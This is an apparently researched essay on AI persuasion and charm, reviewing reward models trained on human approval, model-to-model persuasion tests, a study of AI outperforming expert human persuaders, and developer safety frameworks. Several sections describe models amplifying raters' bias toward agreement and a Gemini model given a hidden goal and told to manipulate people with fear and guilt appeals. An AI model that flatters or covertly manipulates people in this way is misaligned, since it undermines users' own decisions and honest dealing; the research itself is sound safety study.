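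Predicting how people will respond to each of several replies is different from predicting what they will say next, because someone who can do the first fairly well can influence people by choosing the reply with the best predicted response. They don't need any other skill at influencing people, apart from delivering the reply. Hackenburg and colleagues' system worked this way, and models using it persuaded real people more than the same models did without it. Meta's users also gave more hearts to the models trained on predicted hearts.

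The cost is less of an obstacle than the objection implies. One research team collected 56,283 conversations with measured changes of opinion, and companies receive user ratings for free. By 2026, language models were more persuasive than expert human persuaders, even if the models had had little practice.

The objection is stronger for long-term influence, because these procedures mostly reward one reply at a time. Someone who wants to win a friend's trust over several months may have to say something unwelcome in the first week, and a system that always picks the reply predicted to get the most immediate approval would rarely do that. Williams and colleagues tried to train models over conversations of up to ten steps, but the training became unstable and didn't produce much more harmful behaviour than training over one or two steps.

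### Whose charm is it?

Someone who thinks that charm exists only in people can accept the whole mechanism and interpret it differently. On this view, the raters were charmed, the reward model learned what charmed them, and the language model was trained to reproduce it for other people. The warmth that Dawkins enjoyed in Claude would then belong to the thousands of people who compared pairs of replies. Shapira and colleagues' analysis seems to support this, because training amplifies a bias towards agreement that the raters already had.

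One problem with this view is that the raters supplied their susceptibility to charm rather than any charm of their own. A rater who always picks the wittier of two replies may never have made a joke, so the model can't have got its wit from her the way a recording gets its melody from a singer. Similarly, a made-to-measure suit records its owner's measurements, but a good cut is still a quality of the suit rather than of its owner.

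Other people's reactions also shape human charm. A child finds out which faces make his grandmother laugh and makes them more often. A comedian tries forty jokes in small clubs and keeps the ten that get a laugh, so the act he later performs on television reflects what those audiences enjoyed. The audiences may deserve some credit, but we still say the comedian is the funny one.

A critic could reply that the comedian wrote the jokes and uses his own judgement. He might keep a joke that always falls flat because he is sure it's good, which the training procedure would never do. This difference is real, but it concerns his thoughts and intentions, not where other people's approval is stored. The child doesn't use such judgement either. He picked up his manner from his family's smiles without thinking about it, and people still call him charming.

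The charm is also not the same thing as the stored approval, because it can disappear while the stored approval stays the same. If enthusiasm went out of fashion and everyone came to find exclamation marks irritating, the numbers inside Meta's model would be unchanged and would still reflect what people once liked, but nobody would find the model charming. The comedian's old jokes can fail in the same way with a younger audience, even when they are told word for word as the clubs approved them.

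## Machines as listeners

People who think persuasiveness and charm exist only in the response usually mean a human response. On their view, a machine might write a speech that wins over a crowd, but it could not be won over by a speech or even tell that one was good.

In *What Can Automation Tell Us About Agency?* (2007), the rhetoric scholar Carolyn Miller imagined a program called AutoSpeech-Easy that would grade students' speeches on their words, body language and expressiveness. She informally surveyed writing and speech teachers about automated grading and met with resistance, as the teachers felt that a speech needs a living listener. As Reid (2020) recounts in *Synthetic Speech and Negotiation*, Miller thought they objected because automation seems to remove agency "not from the rhetor [speaker] so much as from the audience".

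Miller concluded that rhetorical agency is "the kinetic energy of performance", which speaker and audience generate by attributing agency to each other. Just as a car has kinetic energy only while it moves, agency in her sense belongs to the event and lasts only as long as the event does. It is neither an ability the speaker has beforehand nor an effect the speech leaves behind. Miller, Walsh and colleagues (2016) call this the field's benchmark definition in *The Great Chain of Being*. They take it to mean that a speaker must intend to act as an agent and that others must recognise her as one.

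A student who knows that the listener is a machine has nobody to credit with agency, so the performance lacks that energy. Miller thought this made automated graders rhetorically ineffective and morally problematic. She regarded attributing agency as a matter of "human decency and respect", which we don't owe to machines.

But suppose the student wrongly believes a teacher is watching through the camera. She speaks with her usual nerves and emphasis, and a recording of the speech later persuades her classmates. The attribution was one-sided, so by Miller's definition the original performance had no agency. The speech was still persuasive, so persuasiveness can't be the same as agency in Miller's sense.

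When the speaker is a machine, it may not attribute agency to its human listener. Dawkins treated Claudia as an agent, and its replies were worded as if he were one too. Whether the attribution was mutual depends on whether a program can attribute anything to anyone. Thomas Rickert objected that in Miller's account human attribution "in a sense trumps all", and Reid adds that the account assumes people can freely decide whether to grant agency to machines. Dawkins doesn't seem to have had much choice with Claudia. By 2016 Miller herself listed whether agency belongs only to humans as an open question.

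AutoSpeech-Easy only has to grade speeches, and a grader can give a speech a high grade without agreeing with it. So we should ask separately whether machines can predict how people will respond to a text, whether they can score it by the signals people respond to, and whether a text can change a machine's own answers.

### Software that grades and predicts

Many people already write for algorithms. Job applicants copy phrases from the advertisement into their CVs because screening software may look for them, and publishers word their headlines to rank higher in search results. These algorithms are an audience in the sense that writers adapt their words to them. But nobody thinks the screening software wants to hire the applicant. A CV written to pass the screening may also bore the manager who reads it next.

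Language models can apply more sophisticated criteria. *LLM Can be a Dangerous Persuader* (2025) instructs a model to rate a persuader on a five-point scale. A persuader whose arguments are unconvincing gets a 1, while one who gives reasoned arguments, responds to concerns and shows flexibility gets a 3. Like a count of charismatic tactics, this scale rates what the persuader does, so a persuader can score well even if the listener never changes position.

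On some tasks, such ratings match human ones fairly well. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, 2026) compared GPT-4o's verdicts with 211 human verdicts on which of two texts made the better case. GPT-4o agreed with the human verdicts 77% of the time. Cohen's kappa was 0.62, where 1 is perfect agreement and the measure corrects for agreement by chance. An older model's kappa on the same human verdicts was only 0.46.

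*LLM Persuasiveness Evaluation*, a 2026 review by Dementaviciute and colleagues, covers 30 automated methods from 27 papers. It describes human validation as strong for methods that score arguments and mixed for those that measure changes in belief or behaviour. We should expect this difference if people can admire an argument without accepting it. It is also easier for a machine to match human responses when the people, like the machine, are only judging the argument.

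Developers can also train a smaller program, a classifier, on human choices between pairs of texts. It may simply learn to favour longer texts, because length partly predicts those choices. But when Dementaviciute and colleagues removed the effect of length from one classifier's ranking of 15 models, the new ranking correlated with the old one at 0.93. Subtle persuasion may be a bigger problem. *Can AI-Generated Persuasion Be Detected?* (2026) tested whether software can recognise persuasive writing in six languages. Overt persuasion by language models could be easier to detect than human persuasion, but subtle persuasion by models consistently made detection worse.

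Predicting people's responses requires data on what people did. *Measuring and Improving Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024) drew 1.57 million pairs of texts from social media, in which both texts have much the same meaning but one is more persuasive. In the experiment behind *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026), people rated their support for a proposition after every message they received. Hackenburg and colleagues' reward model is still the best evidence that prediction works, because the replies it selected were more persuasive.

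There seem to be no comparable figures for charisma. The nearest are Yang and colleagues' correlations between vocal features and charisma ratings. The low agreement between their raters limits how closely any machine could match an individual rater.

Researchers also have models play human listeners. *It's the Thought that Counts* (2025) tells a model to simulate a person who gave a statement a certain belief score out of 100. If the simulated person changes their mind, the model has predicted that people like that would too, and the prediction could be wrong. Dementaviciute and colleagues had models try to persuade two simulated people to eat less meat. The models' persuasiveness rankings for the two characters correlated at −0.30, so models that did better with one tended to do slightly worse with the other. Real audiences also differ, but this test can't show whether real people like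 these two would differ in the same way.

A machine can detect that a text is persuasive to people without being persuaded itself, just as a breathalyser can detect drunkenness without being drunk. So humans are not the only ones who can register these qualities, if registering means detecting. But the quality the machine detects still depends on human responses, as do the ratings used to check whether it detected the quality correctly.

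### Models that change their answers

In other experiments, the model answers for itself. Bozdag, Mehri and colleagues (2025), in *Persuade Me if You Can*, had one language model try to persuade another to accept a claim. The listener first gave its agreement on a scale from 1 (completely oppose) to 5 (completely support). It then heard one argument, or several in a longer exchange, and gave a final score. If *s*<sub>0</sub> is the first score and *s*<sub>1</sub> the last, the persuader's result is

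(*s*<sub>1</sub> − *s*<sub>0</sub>) / (5 − *s*<sub>0</sub>) if agreement rose

(*s*<sub>1</sub> − *s*<sub>0</sub>) / (*s*<sub>0</sub> − 1) if agreement fell

One listener at first opposed the claim that social media platforms should not be liable for users' harmful posts, but ended up supporting it. Its agreement rose from 2 to 4, two of the three points available, so the persuader scored 2/3. A move from 4 to 5 would have scored 1, because it covers the whole remaining distance.

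The claims included 961 matters of opinion and 817 wrong answers to factual questions. Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4o, both from 2024, were about equally persuasive, and about 30% more persuasive than the smaller Claude 3 Haiku. As a listener, GPT-4o was over 50% more resistant to false claims than Llama-3.3-70B, though it was more flexible about matters of opinion.

Any single conversation involves both a persuader and a listener, so its result could be due to either. *On the Adaptive Psychological Persuasion of Large Language Models* (2025) defines the listener's resistance as 1 minus the persuader's success rate, so a 70% success rate and 30% resistance describe the same conversations. To separate the two contributions, researchers have to test each persuader with many listeners and each listener with many persuaders, as Bozdag and colleagues did. *Moral Persuasion in Large Language Models*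 (2024) found that models varied far more in how easily they were persuaded than in how well they persuaded others. Two models changed their choice in almost half of a set of morally ambiguous scenarios, but persuasion was largely ineffective when the scenarios were clear.

Tan, Chin and colleagues found limits to GPT-4o's resistance in *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*. When a persuader kept arguing for wrong answers, the model answered only 27% of questions correctly on a demanding test of knowledge and reasoning. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) describes earlier research that found that larger models and those that reason before answering are harder to persuade.

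### Is a changed answer a changed belief?

A model's answer can change even without an argument. Bozdag and colleagues asked the listener models for their opinions five more times without presenting any argument. Llama-3.3-70B's original score matched its most common score for 75% of the claims, compared with 16% for the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. If the smaller model's score moves from 2 to 4 after an argument, the argument may not have caused the change.

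*Persuasion Propagation* (2026) shows why experiments on persuading models need a control condition without persuasion. The researchers tested whether models kept a new stance on a controversial claim after eight unrelated interactions. For a GPT model and a Mistral model, every persuasion tactic made lasting changes more common, and appeals to authority and to evidence worked best. A Llama model made lasting changes most often when the researchers used no tactic.

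A model may also agree just to be agreeable. Bozdag and colleagues had people read 125 of the conversations and judge what the listening model thought, and their judgements matched the model's own reports 76% of the time. This shows that the reports fit what the model wrote, but it could have been sycophantic in both. A better check was to have the listener answer a multiple-choice question afterwards. Depending on the model, the listener both reported supporting a false claim and chose the matching wrong answer in 64% to 78% of cases.

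Some agreement disappeared when the researchers reminded the listener of the false claim and asked for its final opinion. Bozdag and colleagues think that in these conversations a strong listener had changed a weaker persuader's position. The listener then reported agreeing with the persuader, whose position was now much like its own, and the score would have wrongly counted this as a success for the persuader.

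People can also give in without changing their minds. In Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s, some people agreed with a group's obviously wrong judgement about the length of a line, then admitted they had only gone along. Psychologists distinguish such compliance from real acceptance by asking people again in private.

The results of asking a model again in private are harder to interpret. *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026) counts a change as genuine only if GPT-4o-mini still gives the new answer when asked the original question without the persuasive context. But an ordinary conversation doesn't change the numbers inside a language model, so if none of the conversation remained in its input, the model's answer could differ only by chance. Such a check can therefore detect a lasting effect only if it leaves some of the conversation in place.

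Models may change their minds even though each new conversation starts afresh. If a doctor persuades a man with severe amnesia to have a vaccination, and he forgets the discussion by the evening, she still persuaded him and he acted on it. If a model's new answer follows from the argument, survives a change of subject and guides its later choices, it does much of what a changed belief does, for as long as the conversation lasts. Some people will say that a belief requires more than this, as Searle did about intentions, and these experiments can't refute them.

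### The same quality or a different one?

If models and people responded to the same things, arguments selected to convince a model should also convince people. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes et al., 2024) came close to testing this. Two copies of a model argued for different answers to a question about a science-fiction story, and the judge had to choose between the answers without having read the story. Persuasiveness meant the judge's approval. To make its arguments more persuasive, the debater wrote 16 versions of each, and GPT-4-Turbo picked the one it rated most convincing.

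Human judges who read such debates chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% for people who saw only the question and the answers. For model judges, the figures were 76% and 48%. In further tests with model judges, debaters who were more persuasive overall had a bigger advantage when defending the truth. When the judges had only one adviser, who might be arguing for either answer, a more persuasive adviser made them less accurate.

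These results show that people can make good use of arguments a model selected, but not that the selection made the arguments more convincing to people, because the human results come from debaters who had the selection, with no weaker version for comparison. Bozdag and colleagues offer some evidence that model and human listeners agree. Their ranking of three Claude models matched an earlier ranking based on human listeners, although two rankings of three models would match by chance one time in six.

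Dementaviciute and colleagues' larger comparison includes five tests of rational persuasion. Some use a model as the listener, some use one as the judge, and one uses a classifier trained on human choices. The tests' rankings of 15 persuaders correlated at 0.56 on average. Part of that agreement may arise only because more capable models do better on most tests. In a version of Bozdag and colleagues' test, the persuaders' ranking correlated at 0.90 with their general capability. That ranking also correlated at 0.56 with the ranking from another test with a model listener, but this correlation fell to about zero once the researchers controlled for capability.

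The schema for persuasiveness applies to machine audiences without change. GPT-4o is one more audience, alongside the retired engineers and the tenants. A persuader's success with one audience may poorly predict its success with another. For example, o3 failed with the rational bot but succeeded with people. This is a reason to name the audience, but persuasiveness to machines is still the same quality.

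The schema does require the change to result from what the text communicates. Khan and colleagues found that the order and length of the arguments biased model judges, so they ran each judgement twice with the order swapped and limited the number of words. If a model prefers an argument only because it came first, the argument hasn't persuaded it. The same is true of people, who also show such biases. But when a model gives up a position because of evidence it has just read, "persuasive" seems to mean what it means for a human audience, unless persuasion requires a kind of belief that models can't have.

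Charm is harder to apply to a machine audience than persuasion. Meta's reward model could predict hearts, but it was not in a conversation that it could enjoy. A model that changes its answer after an argument at least does something that persuaded people do. None of these experiments found a similar response to charm, such as a model returning to one speaker rather than another without instruction or reward. Even that would not show whether the model liked the speaker.

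## What a measurement of persuasive capability measures

Persuasiveness depends on the audience and the conditions, but people often want a single number for how persuasive a machine is. The usual candidate is the persuasive effect. If listeners rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 after the conversation, then

persuasive effect = average rating after the persuasive conversation − average rating in the control group

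Suppose people who discuss higher water charges with a chatbot give an average rating of 58, and a control group that discusses gardening gives an average rating of 49. The effect is 9 percentage points. Researchers usually ask for a rating before the conversation too. Much of the variation in the final ratings comes from differences in people's first ratings, so adjusting for those makes the estimate more precise.

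The average doesn't show how the change was distributed among people, as with the chatbot that flattered both supporters and opponents of higher charges. It is also hard to interpret without knowing who the audience was, what the issue was, whether people spoke or typed, how long they did so, what instructions the persuader had, and what the result was compared with.

### Machines against experts

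*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) specifies all six. Between October 2025 and May 2026, the researchers ran four experiments comparing AI models from several companies with human persuaders, in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 listeners. They didn't tell the listeners whether their partner was a person or a machine. The conditions in the first three experiments were as follows.

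| Condition | Setting |
|---|---|
| Audience | Adults fluent in English, recruited through a survey website for about £12 an hour |
| Issue | One of ten positions on UK policy |
| Medium | Typed messages, taking turns |
| Length | 2 to 10 turns, typically 6 turns and 14 minutes |
| Instructions to the AI | Persuade by providing information |
| Comparison | A neutral conversation with an AI, or a human persuader |

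Some of the human persuaders were laypeople, including the winners of a four-round online persuasion tournament. Others had debated at world championship level, and each practised on real listeners for about an hour and a half beforehand. A third group was 19 canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations. They received the issues a week in advance and earned £140 an hour. Experts could also win bonuses of £1,000.

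The AI models moved listeners 13.9 points more than the neutral conversation did. Their effect was 8.2 points larger than that of laypeople, 5.9 points larger than that of canvassers, and 4.6 points larger than that of elite debaters. No individual human did better than the AI, and humans within each class differed little, typically by about 0.7 points. A debater or layperson well above their class average would have moved listeners only a point or so more than the others in their class.

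In the fourth experiment, listeners could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised £824,297 for that charity between 2016 and 2023. The AI was Claude Opus 4.6, which the researchers instructed to explain what a donation achieves in practice. Compared with a control conversation, the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and Claude raised it by 21.3 pence. More people donated after talking to Claude, and those who did gave more. Giving up a few pence of unexpected money is a small but real sacrifice, so the result shows that the AI's advantage isn't confined to questionnaires.

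The researchers contacted their listeners again in September 2026. Among the 2,782 who re-rated the policy issues, 5 to 10 months after their conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The humans' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. Those who had taken part in the donation study received another £1, and neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much of it they gave. A measurement of persuasive capability therefore also depends on how long after the conversation the researchers take it.

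### The AI at human speed

The elite debaters typed messages of about 54 words and took a minute and a half over each, while the AI produced 294 words in less than a second. To find out how much these differences mattered, the researchers added a version of the AI limited to roughly the debaters' message length and speed. They also gave some debaters a coaching tool, which let them practise against the AI that had beaten them, review their results and see what it would have said at important moments.

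| Persuader | Words per message | Seconds before replying | Effect compared with the AI at full speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI at full speed | 294 | Under 1 | – |
| Elite debaters | 54 | 95 | −6.0 points |
| Coached elite debaters | 59 | 110 | −4.1 points |
| AI at human length and speed | 55 | 92 | −4.2 points |

(The uncoached debaters are further behind here than in the overall results because this table compares each group only with AI conversations from its own experiment.)

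When limited to human length and speed, the AI only tied with the coached debaters. Its advantage at full speed seems to come from making more factual claims. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when limited. Hackenburg and colleagues compared 13 groups of conversations, some with humans and some with versions of the AI. The average number of claims in a group accounted statistically for 89% of the differences in persuasive effect between the groups (*R*<sup>2</sup> = 0.89). The number of claims would predict the effect of a single conversation much less accurately.

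The claims didn't have to be true. Counting only the accurate ones gave a worse prediction, with an *R*<sup>2</sup> of 0.75. Listeners were also bad at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were wrong had almost no correlation (0.05) with listeners' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up.

One weakness of this explanation is that nobody varied the number of claims by itself, since slowing the AI down also shortened its messages and made people wait. But once the researchers accounted for the number of claims, the remaining difference between AI and humans was small and not statistically significant. Claims were also more closely associated with persuasion than words were. The humans reported that most of their conversations relied more on methods such as telling stories or asking about listeners' values than on facts. These conversations were neither more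 nor less persuasive than the others, so the humans did not lose merely because they used such methods.

The machine's persuasive ability is more than speed, since it matched coached championship debaters at their own pace. But its speed is also part of that ability. A charity choosing between a chatbot and a canvasser should therefore look at the result at full speed, while someone who wants to know whether machines argue better than people, sentence for sentence, should look at the result at human speed.

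Some of the humans' slowness came from the website. It blocked pasting for everyone to keep out AI-generated text, and human persuaders couldn't start typing until their partner had replied. A campaigner with a file of prepared answers would have been quicker, and might have come closer to the AI in persuasiveness.

### Different listeners, different comparisons

The AI's lead over humans was 8.7 points among listeners who were initially less favourable to the position and 3.7 points among those who were more favourable. The scale may explain part of this difference. Someone who starts at 90 can rise by only 10 points, so good and mediocre persuaders will get similar results. Opponents may also raise more objections, which helps a persuader who can answer each one immediately and at length. The size of the lead varied, but the AI was ahead in 45 of the 49 subgroups the researchers examined.

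All these people had signed up for online surveys, and they were talking to strangers. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) covered a wider range of situations, testing Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Some participants discussed a public policy. Others divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, or chose between two invented food supplements. The model had a hidden goal, such as getting people to prefer the risky fund. The control group read a set of cards biased in the same way, so the study compared the model with another attempt at persuasion.

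The model did best against the cards in finance and worst in health. In one experimental condition on health, people who talked to the model were less likely than people who read the cards to become more confident in a view they already leaned towards, so its measured effect was negative. This doesn't show that the conversation put anyone off the supplement, because the health cards, which the researchers presented as reviews from a focus group, were unusually effective. Compared with a chat about gardening, the same conversation might have had a positive measured effect.

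Results in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. On health and policy, Indian participants were less likely to strengthen their beliefs but more likely to take a further step, such as signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus. So a measurement of belief can be a poor guide to action. These comparisons don't show whether the model was more or less persuasive in India, because they didn't subtract what people in each country did after reading the cards. Some of the difference may reflect how people in each country respond to surveys and requests for money.

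### Measuring charm separately

In the donation study, people rated Claude as more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to than the canvassers. These ratings may not show that its charm led people to donate, because they also rated it higher on all 14 questions about possible methods of persuasion, from stirring their emotions to helping them plan what to do. Hackenburg and colleagues note that such uniform ratings may partly reflect a general sense of having been convinced. People who have just given away most of a pound may also like to think well of whoever asked for it.

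Listeners rated both the slowed-down AI's arguments and how much they had learned from it about 12 points lower than for the AI at full speed. They also enjoyed the conversation less, by 6.4 points, and felt less understood, by 6.8, although the AI seemed 7.5 points more human. The long, fast replies evidently made the AI more enjoyable to talk to as well as more convincing, so this experiment can't separate the two.

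A better test would keep the claims the same and vary how they are presented. Researchers could give two groups the same 20 facts about water charges, one in a warm and amusing style and the other in a dry, official style. The experiments with robots that imitated Steve Jobs's speech did something similar. His way of speaking made the robots seem more charming but not significantly more convincing.

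Charm also has no natural baseline. In a persuasion study, a control group provides one, because people have opinions about water charges even if nobody has tried to persuade them. People who had no conversation have no enjoyment to rate, so ratings can only compare one partner with another. Researchers could instead observe what people do when they are free to choose, such as how long they stay and whether they come back.

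In 2024, Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published a test called "Charm Offensive". The laboratory's newer evaluation, which used the cards, focuses on manipulation and covers enjoyment in a questionnaire at the end. In that evaluation, Akbulut and colleagues found that people enjoyed talking to the model least in the health experiments, where it was also least persuasive. Because the evaluation covered only three subject areas and its cards were unusually effective, this is only a hint that charm and persuasion go together.

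Persuasion experiments may also underestimate charm because they pay people to listen. Outside the laboratory, one of the main things charm does is win an audience. A dull speaker with many facts can do well with paid listeners who have agreed to a conversation, but at a party people would walk away after the first few facts. Experiments may underestimate charisma for the same reason, since people seek out charismatic leaders without being paid, and bring their friends.

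### What developers count as dangerous

The first version of OpenAI's rules for dangerous capabilities covered persuasion. Its highest threshold, according to thezvi in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, was content that could "convince almost anyone to take action on a belief" against their own interests. An average effect can't show whether a model has reached that threshold. An average shift of 13.9 points among willing volunteers could occur even if no argument would move a large minority of them, and the threshold depends on whether a model can persuade such people.

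The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) no longer lists persuasion as a capability that the company tracks or is still researching. To be tracked, a capability must create a risk that is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI said that persuasion doesn't fit these criteria. That is understandable, because opinions usually change slowly and other people can argue back. No one knows how many points of attitude change would cause harm on that scale. The framework still includes persuasion as part of another research category, long-range autonomy, which covers a model's ability to trick people when an attack requires it.

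Critics objected to the change. thezvi accepted that many aspects of persuasion need a response from society, but denied that this relieves OpenAI of responsibility. The framework may soon change again. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that a new version was under way, though OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, still linked to the April 2025 version. OpenAI also has a separate document on how its models should behave. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that the document's October 2026 revision tells models to be honest and to help users make their own decisions. OpenAI admits that its current models don't fully follow it.

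Google added a threshold for "harmful manipulation" to its *Frontier Safety Framework* in September 2025. Under the current version (2026), a model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes contexts, and if severe harm could reasonably be expected to follow. The baseline for comparison is a world without generative AI. Google acknowledges that such harm would develop slowly and that society could defend itself, so it requires less costly security, but it still includes manipulation in the framework. It calls the threshold exploratory and doesn't specify how large a change counts as substantial.

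Both companies' thresholds concern what a model *can* do, which may differ from what it will do. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (2026), by Kowal, Timm and colleagues, tested whether models would agree to argue for things such as radicalisation. OpenAI's and Anthropic's recent models almost never did, while Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any request. Refusing doesn't reduce a model's ability to persuade, but it matters a great deal to anyone who hoped to use that ability.

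A model that uses manipulative tactics more often isn't necessarily more persuasive. When Akbulut and colleagues gave Gemini a hidden goal in conversations about public policy and told it to manipulate people, 30.3% of its replies contained a manipulative tactic. When they gave it only the goal, 8.8% did. Yet people's beliefs and actions didn't differ significantly between the two conditions. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change. Perhaps they put people off, or the model used them when a conversation was already going badly.

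### Is there a ceiling?

Some people doubt that even a much more intelligent machine could be vastly more persuasive than we are. They think persuasion is less like chess, where the best players keep beating excellent ones, than like noughts and crosses, where you soon learn never to lose and then have nothing left to learn. This is because listeners are unpredictable and resist when they notice someone trying to persuade them. Politicians with a supposed genius for persuasion typically rose to power once, at a moment that suited them. Salespeople need some skill, but beyond a fairly modest level they succeed mainly by finding the right customers and making many attempts.

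People who argue that a machine could be extraordinarily persuasive usually point to humans who had that gift. Napoleon, Lenin and Hitler all began without power and came to rule large countries. Lenin and Hitler had written about their plans years earlier, so it is hard to attribute their success to luck alone. Lyndon Johnson was famous for winning over one senator after another. If people could do this, a more capable machine presumably could too, and it could wait for a suitable moment or support several human allies at once.

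These examples are weaker than they look, because we chose them after seeing who won. Many other people have wanted to rule a country and written down how they would do it, and we have never heard of most of them. The successful ones also relied on things other than persuasion, such as armed force, party organisation or, in Johnson's case, favours and threats. A better example is Daryl Davis, a Black American musician who had no power over the Ku Klux Klan members he befriended, some of whom then left the Klan. But he built those friendships over years, and we can't know how many of the men would have left anyway.

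The contest with experts provides some firmer evidence. Human persuaders of the same class differed so little that talent seems to matter less than we tend to assume, at least in short typed conversations about policy, which supports the sceptics. But the AI beat all the human persuaders, so the narrow range of human ability is not the limit of what is possible.

The AI's method may also have a limit. Going from 12 claims to 37 added about 4.2 points, or roughly 2.6 points for each doubling. If the number of claims is what matters and the pattern continues, adding another 13.9 points would take about 1,500 claims in a 14-minute conversation, or nearly two per second. People couldn't read that fast, since six messages of 294 words each already take an average adult about seven minutes. To do much better, a future machine would need more effective claims or some other method. Training on measured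 changes of opinion is one way to look for them, and it has already produced gains in some models.

Some people expected machines to overtake us in mathematics long before persuasion, because humans have been evolving to persuade one another for a very long time. That advantage was evidently not enough in typed conversation. It may matter more in person, where people can use their faces, voices and reputations, but the evidence so far gives this idea only modest support. Hackenburg and colleagues cite recent studies in which political messages were only slightly more persuasive on video than in text, and in which skilled, sympathetic listening did not make video conversations more persuasive. Neither study tested persuasion by someone the audience had known and trusted for years.

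Even if one conversation can achieve only a little, a machine can hold a great many of them. A chatbot could spend fifteen minutes with each of ten million willing voters, which no politician could do. It would probably have to talk to them again shortly before the election, since most of the effect would otherwise have faded, and by then other parties might be using chatbots too.
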